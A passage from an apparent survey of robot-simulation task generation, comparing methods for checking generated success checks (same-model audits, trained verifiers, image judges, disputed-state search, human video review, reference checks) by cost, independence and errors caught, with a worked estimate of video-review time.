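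Wan and colleagues also compare verifiers by availability, meaning how little computation their verdicts take and how early and often they come, and by credibility, meaning how much we can infer about the task from a high score. In their survey, credibility tends to fall as availability rises. A generated success check is highly available, since it can run at every simulation step with almost no added computation. The methods in this table are somewhat less available but give more credible verdicts.

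| Method | Cost | Independence from the check's author | Errors it can catch | Errors it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits by agents of the same model, as in *Gym-Anything for Robotics* | Up to 18 audits (six agents, three rounds) | Low: new prompt, same model | Faulty logic, wrong thresholds, some unstated limits | Misreadings that the model repeats |
| Verifier trained on generated checks, as in Yue and colleagues | Many simulated runs for training, then little per task | Low: separate model, but labels from the generated checks | Tasks that are unlikely to work | Lax or wrong checks |
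| Image-based judge, as in Liu and colleagues | One model call per subtask | Medium: different evidence, often a different model | Visible failures that the check accepts | Contact, release, small gaps |
| Search for disputed states, with a reviewer who never sees the code, as in Song and colleagues | $0.78 in model calls and 18 minutes per task | Medium: the reviewer works from the instruction and pictures | Loopholes that ordinary runs may not reach | States the search does not propose |
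| People watching videos, as for GenSim | 5 to 17 seconds per video | High | Misreadings and visible failures | States that no video shows |
| Human-written reference check, as in *SEES* | A programmer's time for each task | High | Any difference in verdict on the states tested | Faults that both checks share |

Song and colleagues tested hand-written checks, but their search should also work on generated checks because it needs only the instruction, the code and a simulator.

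People can also use the image-based judge to choose which runs to watch. Watching all 1,000 accepted runs in the example above would take 3 hours and 20 minutes at the GenSim reviewers' average of about 12 seconds per video. Watching only the 284 that the judge rejected would take 57 minutes, and reviewers who made no mistakes would find 77 of the 100 failures. The other 23 would be among the 716 runs that both the check and the judge accepted. A random sample of 100 of those runs would take another 20 minutes to watch and contain about three failures on average, enough to show that some errors remain but not to estimate their rate precisely.
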